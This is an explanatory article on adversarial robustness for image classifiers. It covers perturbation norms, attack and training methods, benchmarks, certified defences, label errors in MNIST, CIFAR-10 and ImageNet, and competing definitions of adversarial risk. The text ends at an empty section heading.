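# Human Perception as the Ground Truth for Image Labels in Robustness Theory

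## Images as vectors, small perturbations and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure sets using many labelled pictures. They are very accurate on ordinary photographs, but someone who knows the network can usually change the label it gives a photograph by altering the photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have worked on this weakness since 2013. The study of such alterations, and of classifiers that withstand them, is called adversarial robustness.

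An altered picture counts against a classifier only if the classifier labels it incorrectly, and the correct label for an everyday picture is whatever people see in it. Human perception is therefore the ground truth, or standard of correctness, for the field's theorems, training methods and benchmarks. Researchers seldom ask anyone to look at the altered pictures, and instead assume that the correct label has not changed.

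### Pictures as lists of numbers

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, and a computer stores each pixel of a colour picture as three numbers, for the strength of red, green and blue. With the usual 8 bits per number, each is a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers generally divide by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1 and neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart. Listing all the values in a single row turns the picture into a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per value. A classifier is a function *f* from such vectors to a set of labels.

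The experiments repeatedly use three collections of labelled pictures. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, so each picture is a list of 784 numbers, most of them close to 0 (no ink) or 1 (ink). CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Yuan, He and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples*, 2017). Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains about 14 million photographs. The standard benchmark uses a subset covering 1,000 classes, and classifiers commonly take the photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers. A picture's *original label* is the one the dataset gives it before anyone alters the picture.

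A perturbation, written δ, is a second list of the same length, which an attacker adds to the picture *x* entry by entry to get *x* + δ. To call δ small one needs a measure of length, and the field borrows a family of them from mathematics, the ℓp norms:

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit it alone remains, so that the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ0 norm counts changed pixels and ignores how far each of them moved. (Strictly it is no norm at all, since doubling a perturbation leaves the count as it was, but the name has stuck.)

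The *perturbation budget*, ε, is the maximum size of the attacker's perturbation, measured in a stated norm. The choice of norm matters as much as the number. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value in the image slightly, while an ℓ0 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels completely. An ℓ2 budget allows fewer large changes or more small ones. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one value by all 255 steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

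The most studied budget is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, under which no value may move by more than 8 steps. The longest such perturbation in the ℓ2 norm changes each of the image's 3,072 values by plus or minus 8/255, or about 0.0314. The squares of these changes add up to about 3.02, so the perturbation's ℓ2 length is about 1.74. In general, the ℓ2 length is at most √n times the ℓ∞ size, where n is the number of values, so the same change per value makes a longer vector in a larger image.

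| Dataset | Values per picture | ℓ∞ budget | Largest ℓ2 length it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.25 | 7.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 6.09 |

Researchers also test CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and each budget allows some perturbations that the other excludes. Changing every value by 8 steps fits the ℓ∞ budget, but the resulting perturbation is more than three times too long for the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget allows a single value to change by about 127 steps if no others change, which is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

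### The discovery of adversarial examples

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep networks. Spammers added extra characters to their emails to get past filters, and Yuan and colleagues trace the formal study of evasion to such cases. The present field began with a finding in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They took a picture *x*, chose a wrong label *l*, and looked for the perturbation *r* of smallest ℓ2 length such that the network labels *x* + *r* as *l* and every pixel value of *x* + *r* stays between 0 and 1. Finding this *r* exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so they used an optimisation routine to minimise a weighted sum of the size of *r* and the network's loss for the label *l*, which falls as the network comes closer to predicting *l*.

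Szegedy and colleagues' search succeeded for every network and every picture they tried. In one demonstration, they took a random selection of pictures that AlexNet, an ImageNet network, classified correctly, and altered them so that it labelled every one "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two steps on a 0-to-255 scale. They named the altered pictures *adversarial examples*.

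Adversarial examples made for one network also fooled others, so they were hard to dismiss as a quirk of a single network. MNIST digits altered to fool one small network gave a second, smaller network an error rate of 20.3%, though digits altered to fool the second gave the first an error rate of only 6.6%. Random noise of greater average size caused no errors in either. Szegedy and colleagues also found that a network could do worse on digits that were easier for people to read. It correctly labelled 51% of digits covered in random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but none of the adversarial digits, which looked nearly unchanged.

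To explain why such small perturbations are enough, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed to the number of dimensions. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96m. To get the same shift by changing a single value of typical weight, the attacker would have to move it by about 96 times its full range. Adding pixels increases the perturbation's effect on the sum, but its ℓ∞ size stays at ε.

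Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and turned it into an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the training cost, θ the network's parameters and y the correct label. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the cost, and the attacker changes all the values at once. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation. Even so, with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it caused one network to mislabel 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

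### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train the network on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this using their fast method and cut that error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped (86.2%), because random changes mostly cancel out when the network sums them, while a deliberate attack chooses changes that add up.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave *adversarial training* its standard form, as a problem of minimising a maximum:

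min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker finds the allowed perturbation that makes the loss L largest, and in the outer part, the trainer chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner part. PGD takes many small fast gradient sign steps and brings the perturbation back inside the budget after each one. Their best networks were 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried.

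The label y in the formula stays fixed whatever δ the attack finds, so the trainer pairs the perturbed image with the original image's label. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial training replaces the human labeller with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The usual score for a trained model is its *robust accuracy*, the share of test images on which no attack within the budget moves the model off the original label. Nobody can try every perturbation, so in practice the score depends on how good the attacks are, and for years many defences looked strong only because their inventors had tested them with poor attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to address this problem. It is a fixed set of four attacks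 that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs, without gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models.

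AutoAttack is the standard test used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in *RobustBench* (2020). The leaderboard fixes the perturbation budgets at ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. It excludes some kinds of model, such as those with random components, on which standard attacks tend to fail for reasons unrelated to real robustness.

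RobustBench's ℓ∞ table for CIFAR-10 lists an ordinarily trained network at 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0.0% under attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04% under attack. The top-ranked model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), scores 93.68% on unaltered pictures and 73.71% under attack, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Scores under attack are only upper bounds, because a stronger attack can lower them. MeanSparse, in second place, scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would put it first, but a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

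Robustness has so far come with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust models on this table, with an average accuracy of 87.49% on such pictures, compared with 99.50% for the best standard classifier.

### Certified defences

A *certified defence* uses a proof instead of a search for attacks. For a given picture, it gives a radius, in a stated norm, within which no perturbation can change the model's label. One way to get such a radius is to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant, L, which bounds how fast its outputs can change as the input changes. If the top class's score exceeds the next highest by a margin M, then no perturbation of ℓ2 length up to M/(L√2) can change the label, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

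Randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, works with any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise of spread σ to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the top class wins a share p_A of the vote and the runner-up p_B, the answer holds within an ℓ2 radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is about 0.64. Since the shares come from a finite sample, the guarantee holds with high probability, short of certainty.

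The measure here is certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which the proof covers the whole budget. It gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and 12% at a radius of 3. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound were smaller for a long time, but in *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet.

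A certificate proves that the model's label is stable, but not that it is right. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong about a picture will, with a certificate, be provably wrong about the whole neighbourhood. To certify correctness, the model would need access to the ground truth when it is used, and they know of no method that comes close to this.

### The assumption about the label

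Adversarial training, AutoAttack, the RobustBench leaderboard and certified robust accuracy all compare the model's prediction on *x* + δ with the original label of *x*. This comparison is fair only if the perturbation does not change the correct label. Szegedy and colleagues stated as fact that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, and considered the ℓ∞ ball a natural choice while calling for better ones. RobustBench uses perturbation budgets from earlier literature, "chosen such that the true label should stay the same".

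The argument that a classifier should ignore the very smallest perturbations does not depend on human perception. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to a perturbation below that precision. A budget of 8/255 is well above it. A perturbation of that size changes the stored image, and whether the new image still shows a cat depends on what people see. For their own much larger MNIST budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues report in a footnote that human observers read such digits without difficulty, but they describe no experiment.

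So the assumption is that people would still give every test picture its original label after any perturbation within the budget. Where that fails, a classifier that keeps the original label gets credit for a wrong answer, and one that agrees with people is marked as fooled.

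## Where the correct label of an image comes from

Whether a perturbation has changed the correct label depends on what the correct label of the altered image is, so the standard has to cover images that appear in no dataset. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define one as an idealised function, the *labelling oracle*:

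O : ℝᵈ → {1, …, C} ∪ {⊥}

Here ℝᵈ is the space of all lists of d pixel values, the numbers 1 to C stand for the classes, and ⊥ stands for "no label". The oracle O assigns every image its true label, or ⊥ if people recognise none of the classes in it. In a digit task, O(x) is the digit that people read in x, and a picture of random dots gets ⊥.

In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any image x* made so that the classifier f disagrees with the oracle O (f(x*) ≠ O(x*)). Tramèr and colleagues note that this definition is hard to use because it requires knowing O. Researchers therefore restrict the attacker to small perturbations of an original image x and assume that O(x*) = O(x). The framework also assumes that every dataset label agrees with the oracle.

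Nobody can compute O, so in practice researchers use a panel of people instead. Tramèr and colleagues recruited 40 people, each of whom classified 100 digits. Half were ordinary MNIST digits, and half were digits the researchers had edited to try to change their class. An edit succeeded if at least 70% of the panel agreed on a label different from the original.

The threshold hardly matters for ordinary digits, because everyone agreed on 98 out of 100 and more than 90% agreed on the other two. It matters for the edited digits, since on some of them no label reached 70%. The oracle has no output for a split panel, because ⊥ means that people see no class, not that some see a 3 and others a 5. To compare models with people, Tramèr and colleagues dropped the threshold and used the panel's most common answer.

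### How the datasets got their labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) summarises the different ways the standard datasets got their labels. For MNIST, US Census Bureau employees and high-school students filled in forms that told them which digits to copy, and each label is the digit the form specified. A label can therefore be wrong because the writer ignored the instructions, or doubtful because the handwriting is ambiguous.

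According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 is a labelled part of a much larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. Its images came from internet searches for the class names. Labellers then removed the images that did not match the name searched for. Each image was supposed to show one prominent object of the class, which could be partly hidden as long as the labeller could identify it.

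ImageNet's makers also began with searches, using terms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They then hired workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Several workers saw each image with a category and answered whether the image contained an object of that category. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), an image passed only if a convincing majority said yes.

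For both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a search engine proposed the label and people confirmed or rejected it. Nobody asked the ImageNet workers which of the 1,000 classes suited an image best. Workers could have confirmed any of several labels for a cluttered photograph, so its label depends on which search found it. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) gives the example of a photograph labelled "computer mouse" that also shows objects from seven other ImageNet classes, including a desk, a keyboard and a mobile phone.

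### CIFAR-10H: about fifty votes per image

A single label does not show how many people would agree with it. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) measured this agreement by collecting new judgments for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, published as CIFAR-10H. The researchers recruited 2,571 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person classified 200 images by clicking one of the ten class names, as quickly and accurately as possible but with no time limit. An obvious image appeared after every 20 to check attention, and the researchers discarded the answers of the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. That left 511,400 judgments, with 47 to 63 per image and an average of 51.

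People mostly agreed with the dataset's labels. *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) reports from the same data that the original label received an average of 95% of the votes per image. But the share ranged from 9% to 100%, and about 30% of the images accounted for most of the disagreement. Peterson and colleagues had chosen CIFAR-10 partly because its images are so small. People disagree so rarely about sharp photographs of distinct classes that measuring their disagreement would take far more votes.

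Some of the disagreement reflects the particular image, not only carelessness. Peterson and colleagues trained some networks on each image's own votes and others on the average votes for its class. The first group better predicted how people had voted on images left out of the training. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) later turned the votes into a score for how uncertain each label is.

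CIFAR-10H is an incomplete stand-in for the labelling oracle because its votes can show that people are divided but not that an image deserves "no label". Participants had to choose one of the ten classes, even if they saw nothing recognisable in a blurred image.

### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt and colleagues looked for label errors in two steps. An algorithm first picked out test images for which a trained network's predictions pointed to a class other than the given label. Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each of these images, next to examples of both classes, and chose the given label, the alternative, both or neither. The given label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five chose it.

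On CIFAR-10 this procedure found 54 errors among the 10,000 test images. In 18 cases a majority preferred the alternative label, in four a majority chose neither label, and in the other 32 no answer won a majority. So more than half of the "errors" are images people did not agree about. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use as a test set, the procedure found 2,916 errors.

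Those counts leave out any mistakes that the algorithm missed. To estimate how many it missed in ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues had expert reviewers examine a sample that included images the algorithm had not flagged. The reviewers looked up unfamiliar classes and spent an average of 67 seconds per image, compared with the workers' five. They judged 16% of the unflagged images to be mislabelled, which puts ImageNet's total error rate near 20%.

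Two other teams relabelled the whole validation set, one before this study and one after it. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports that its new labels remove more than half of the mistakes. It also found that recent models' predictions had begun to match the new labels better than the original labels did. Volkov and colleagues started from scratch with seven trained annotators, who could consult the predictions of AI models. They found about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including those of the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes.

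| Test images | Who checked | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Northcutt and colleagues, flagged images only | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Northcutt and colleagues, flagged images only | 0.54% |
| ImageNet, sample of 1,500 | *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* | 0.33% |
| ImageNet validation set | Northcutt and colleagues, flagged images only | 5.83% |
| ImageNet validation set | Northcutt and colleagues, with expert estimate | about 20% |
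| ImageNet validation set | Volkov and colleagues, all images | about 12% |

The figures for ImageNet differ partly because the checkers meant different things by "wrong". Expert reviewers faulted 16% of the unflagged images, but 9.1 of those 16 percentage points were images that showed both the given class and another. Volkov and colleagues accept the original label in such cases. They found more than one class in 33.3% of the images, whereas earlier relabelling projects had found between 11% and 21.6%. They first asked annotators to mark every object, but the answer depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they narrowed the task to objects that stand out at first sight.

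The assumption that dataset labels agree with the oracle is therefore nearly true for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but clearly false for ImageNet, where roughly one image in eight is mislabeled. A model that keeps the original label on one of those images under attack is still wrong.

### The source account and the judgment account

A label can only be wrong relative to some standard, and the corrections above use two different ones. Volkov and colleagues changed one label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder". The two snakes look almost identical to a non-expert, and the team confirmed the change by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The new label is right because the animal in front of the camera was a sidewinder. On this *source account*, the correct label depends on what someone photographed or wrote. Northcutt and colleagues instead corrected a CIFAR-10 label by relying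 on a majority of five people who looked at the image. On this *judgment account*, the correct label depends on what people judge the image to show.

For most photographs the choice makes no difference, because a photograph of a cat usually looks like a cat. The accounts give different labels when an image looks like something other than what it came from.

Suppose a labeller sees a sharp photograph of a cat and labels it "cat". Someone then shrinks the photograph to 32 by 32 pixels, and most people now take the animal for a dog. The thumbnail's label is "cat" on the source account and "dog" on the judgment account. The CIFAR-10H votes measure the judgment label, since Battleday and colleagues showed participants the thumbnails enlarged to 160 by 160 pixels, which adds no detail.

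A photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog could in principle shrink to exactly the same 3,072 numbers. Under the source account, the two thumbnails would then have different correct labels, and no classifier could get both right, because a classifier gives one answer for each list of numbers. The labelling oracle does too, so its definition rules out the source account.

Medical examples support the source account. Suppose a scan is labelled "malignant" because a biopsy, a laboratory examination of the patient's tissue, found cancer. If every radiologist reads the scan as harmless, they are all mistaken, because the correct label depends on the tissue and their opinion is only evidence about it.

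Some everyday image classes work the same way. Northcutt and colleagues found that a correction could be wrong even when all five workers agreed on it. In another case, workers misjudged an image of a camel spider, which is neither a tick (its label) nor a scorpion (the algorithm's proposal).

The source account is hard to apply to some handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. The original writer wrote a 3, but anyone who reads the edited digit as a 3 has misread it. A defender of the source account could say that whoever edited the digit is its new writer and meant a 5. That works for the digits that one of the researchers edited by hand, but not for those that a program edited, because nobody wrote those or meant anything by them.

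### Altered images have no source of their own

An adversarial example is usually like those program-edited digits. A camera recorded the photograph *x*, but an optimisation routine produced *x* + δ, which is not a photograph of any scene. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, makes this point about adversarial examples in general, arguing that people reliably see a certain kind of object in them but that there is usually no fact about what the examples "really" depict.

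A defender of the source account could accept that such an image has no correct label. In that case no classifier can be wrong about it, and adversarial examples are not errors. Alternatively, the altered image could inherit the label of the original photograph, which is how adversarial training assigns labels. But this rule doesn't limit the size of the change. Someone could alter a photograph of a cat, one pixel value at a time, until it was identical to a photograph of a truck, and its label would still be "cat". The obvious limit is the point where people stop seeing a cat, but setting it there relies on the judgment account, which needs only the image and some people to look at it.

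Inheritance is more plausible for the medical scan. The hospital needs to know about the patient, and tampering with the file does not change the tumour, so the hospital still wants the original diagnosis. But if the tampering has removed every trace of the tumour from the scan, a classifier that sees only the scan cannot be expected to make that diagnosis.

In some attacks, the attacker alters a physical object instead of an image file, so the correct label is still set by what the camera recorded. Buckner describes stickers that make a recognition system classify a stop sign as a yield sign, and patterned glasses that let a man pass as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. The correct labels are still "stop sign" and the man's own name, because those are what was in front of the camera. When an attacker perturbs a stored image, which is the kind of change ℓp budgets describe, there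 is no fact about what a camera recorded to set the perturbed image's label.

### Features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that suggests an alternative to the judgment account for altered images. The researchers altered training pictures slightly until a network assigned them to a different class, then relabelled each picture with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the new dataset would have seemed mislabelled to a person. Yet networks trained only on these pictures classified unaltered pictures well.

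The networks could not have learned this from what people see in the pictures, because that did not match the labels. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also go with the class in ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns *non-robust features* because they help predict the label but a small perturbation can reverse them. In a second experiment, the team removed these features from the training pictures. Networks trained on the modified pictures were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

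Several research groups tested the findings in a published discussion. According to Buckner, even the initial sceptics could not refute them, and ended up replicating and extending them. The findings also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Both networks have learned the same features, because those features are present in the data.

This makes it less obvious that the network is the one in error when it labels an altered image of a dog "cat". The network may be responding to a pattern that does correlate with cats, and people may miss the pattern only because their eyesight is limited.

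Buckner compares the situation to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain future time or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Likewise, ordinary pictures of cats fit both the rule "it looks like a cat to people" and the rule "it has the invisible cat pattern". The two rules give different answers only on altered pictures, so no number of ordinary pictures is enough to tell which rule is correct.

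The philosopher W. V. Quine answered Goodman by arguing that evolution shaped people to notice similarities that were useful to their ancestors. This is a reason to trust human perception as a starting point, but, as Buckner observes, it does not show that features people fail to notice are less reliable.

However, a feature can be useful for prediction without being part of the thing in the picture. Buckner argues for a third category besides signal and noise, the *artefact*, which a method of observation produces systematically. A lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates where the light came from, but there was no flare in the scene. Non-robust features might likewise be by-products of how neural networks process images, or they might be real properties that people cannot detect. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage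 that looks uniformly dark to people.

Buckner leaves open which of these the non-robust features are, but proposes ways to find out. Researchers could trace features to design choices in the network, check whether very different methods detect the same feature, and test whether intervening on the feature changes anything else in the world. The answer may also depend on the purpose, since a film director who wants lens flares in a scene does not regard them as artefacts.

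Whatever those investigations find, the correct labels for everyday images come from people. "Cat" and "truck" in CIFAR-10 are human categories, and people decided which images belonged in them. Non-robust features are called "predictive" only because they predict labels that people approved, so when such a feature indicates a different label from the one people choose, there is no reason to follow the feature. Peterson and colleagues take the same view of image classification in general, and call people the "gold standard" for estimating how likely each label is, given the image.

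Most people would accept a vet's opinion or a genetic test over their own first impression of whether an odd-looking animal is a cat, so one might object to treating human perception as the final authority on labels. But they are deferring on a fact about an animal, and an altered image has no animal of its own for a vet to examine.

The reply applies only to tasks that human categories define. Buckner is mainly concerned with science, especially predicting how proteins fold, where the correct answer is a molecular structure and human intuition has no special authority. Medical scans are a similar case, because doctors can check a diagnosis with a biopsy. If a network picked up features that radiologists cannot see, those features might predict biopsy results better than the radiologists do.

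## Which label counts after a perturbation, and what impossibility theorems assume

When a perturbation changes what people see, a classifier's answer on the altered image can match the original label or the new one, but not both. Researchers have defined adversarial risk, the probability that an attack succeeds, sometimes using the original label and sometimes the new one. The choice determines which classifiers count as robust and what follows from a group of theorems, most of them from 2018, that appear to show that robust classifiers cannot exist.

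### Two definitions of adversarial risk

Take a classifier f, the labelling oracle O, a perturbation budget ε and a randomly chosen image x. The images within distance ε of x form a ball around it, and the attacker may choose any image z in that ball. The *constant-in-the-ball risk* compares the classifier's answer on z with the correct label of x:

R_const(f) = Pr over x [ some z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε has f(z) ≠ O(x) ]

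The *exact-in-the-ball risk* compares it with the correct label of z itself:

R_exact(f) = Pr over x [ some z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε has f(z) ≠ O(z) ]

A classifier passes the constant test at x if it outputs O(x) at every point of the ball. It passes the exact test if it agrees with the oracle at every point of the ball. With a perturbation budget of zero, both risks equal the ordinary error rate.

These names come from *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* by Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) had already sorted the definitions then in use in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, calling the constant version "corrupted instance" and the exact version "error region". They also listed a third, "prediction change", under which an attack succeeds if f(z) ≠ f(x), whatever the correct label is. They found prediction change in work by Szegedy and colleagues,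 and corrupted instance in work by Mądry and colleagues. These last two definitions agree wherever the classifier labels x correctly.

Robust accuracy is one minus the constant-in-the-ball risk, with the dataset's label replacing O(x) and a set of attacks replacing the search over z. The constant definition therefore gives the altered image the same label as the original. That suits the case of the hospital with a tampered scan, while the exact definition fits the judgment account.

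### When the definitions agree

If every allowed perturbation preserves the oracle's label, so that O(z) = O(x) for every z in the ball around every x, then f(z) ≠ O(x) and f(z) ≠ O(z) are the same condition. The two definitions therefore give the same risk.

Diochnos and colleagues call this condition "truth proximity". The argument works for one image at a time, so it also limits how far the risks can differ when the condition fails for some images. The two tests can only disagree at an x whose ball contains an image with a different correct label, and therefore

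|R_const(f) − R_exact(f)| ≤ Pr over x [ some z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε has O(z) ≠ O(x) ]

The right-hand side is the share of images that an attacker could alter, within the budget, so that people would label them differently. It does not depend on the classifier. If that share were 3%, a model with a true robust accuracy of 70% would have an exact-in-the-ball risk between 27% and 33%.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, make the usual assumption that this share is negligible. They write that a small perturbation "(almost) always" leaves the correct label unchanged, and they treat the definitions as nearly equivalent.

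### A one-dimensional example

An example where each input is a single number shows the difference. The oracle assigns class A to numbers below 0 and class B to all others. The input is 0.3, which belongs to B, and the attacker's budget is 0.5, so the attacker can reach any number from −0.2 to 0.8.

| Classifier | Constant test at 0.3 | Exact test at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle itself, which switches at 0 | fails at z = −0.1 | passes |
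| Always answers B | passes | fails at z = −0.1 |
| Switches from A to B at 0.1 | fails at z = 0.05 | fails at z = 0.05 |

The oracle is right about every number, so its exact-in-the-ball risk is zero. But it fails the constant test because it correctly answers A at −0.1, where the test counts only B as correct. The classifier that always answers B passes the constant test, though it is wrong about every negative number. Only the third classifier fails both tests, because it is wrong at 0.05, where the correct label is still B. If the budget shrinks to 0.2, the whole ball lies inside class B, so the two tests give the same result for any classifier.

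Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which each input is a string of bits and the label depends on whether an odd or an even number of certain bits are 1. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label, so a classifier that has learned the rule perfectly fails the constant test on every input, even if the attacker may flip only one bit. They also point out that in a bounded space, such as the space of images, a classifier could pass the test against an attacker with a large enough budget only by giving one answer everywhere.

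Ordinary learning methods can also produce the opposite failure, where a classifier looks robust because its output doesn't change when it should. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output 1 only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the correct rule has 10 bits on its list and the learned rule has 100. By their formulas, changing the learned rule's answer on a random string takes 50 bit flips on average, which looks like strong robustness. But reaching a string on which the learned rule is wrong takes at most 11 flips on average. For example, if the longer list includes the shorter one, an attacker can set the 10 shared bits to 1. The correct answer is then 1, but the learned rule almost always still outputs 0 because some of the other 90 bits are 0. One of the standard learning algorithms they tested tends to produce lists that are too long in this way.

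### Counting only perturbations that keep the human label

A third approach is to compare the classifier with people and to disregard perturbations that change people's answer. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, start from a reference classifier g, which for vision tasks is "the human vision system". A perturbation δ within the budget is adversarial only if it meets all of these conditions:

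f(x) = g(x),  g(x + δ) = g(x),  f(x + δ) ≠ g(x)

So the model labels the original image correctly, and the perturbation changes the model's answer but would not change people's. An error on the original image counts as an ordinary error. In the one-dimensional example, the oracle passes this test and the classifier that switches at 0.1 fails it.

Suggala and colleagues proposed the change because earlier work had argued that high accuracy and robustness conflict, which seemed odd because people appear to have both. They traced the conflict to the constant definition. If two images less than ε apart have different correct labels, a classifier that gets both right must change its answer between them, and the constant definition penalises it for doing so. They proved that the conflict disappears when g is the reference, assuming that g is Bayes optimal, meaning that it always picks the most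 probable label. Any classifier that minimises a weighted sum of ordinary risk and their adversarial risk is then Bayes optimal too. They justified the assumption for human labelling tasks by pointing out that people produced the labels.

They also showed that the old definition gives the same result if the probability is zero that a random image lies within ε of one with a different most probable label, which is truth proximity again. The robust networks on public leaderboards are less accurate on unaltered images. The proof shows that this loss of accuracy need not follow from the task itself, but it does not explain the loss because it allows the classifier to be any function.

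However, their definition misses some errors. The classifier that always answers B passes this definition at 0.3, because the classifier is wrong only on perturbations that change the correct label, and the definition excludes those. Only exact-in-the-ball risk counts an error when a perturbation changes the oracle's label and the classifier's answer does not change to match.

Later works still require an unchanged label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) includes this requirement in its definition of an adversarial perturbation, so the true labelling function has no adversarial perturbations at any input. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) interprets the ground truth as how a human would classify the data, and adds the value "nonrelevant" for inputs outside every class. The original and altered images must belong to the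 same class, and neither may be nonrelevant.

The extra "no label" value also matters for exact-in-the-ball risk. A classifier that must always choose a class is wrong wherever the labelling oracle returns "no label". If the perturbation budget is large enough to turn a photograph of a cat into a grey blur, every such classifier fails the exact test on that photograph. The definition must either let the classifier abstain or exclude images with no label from the ball.

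### Why most work uses the constant definition

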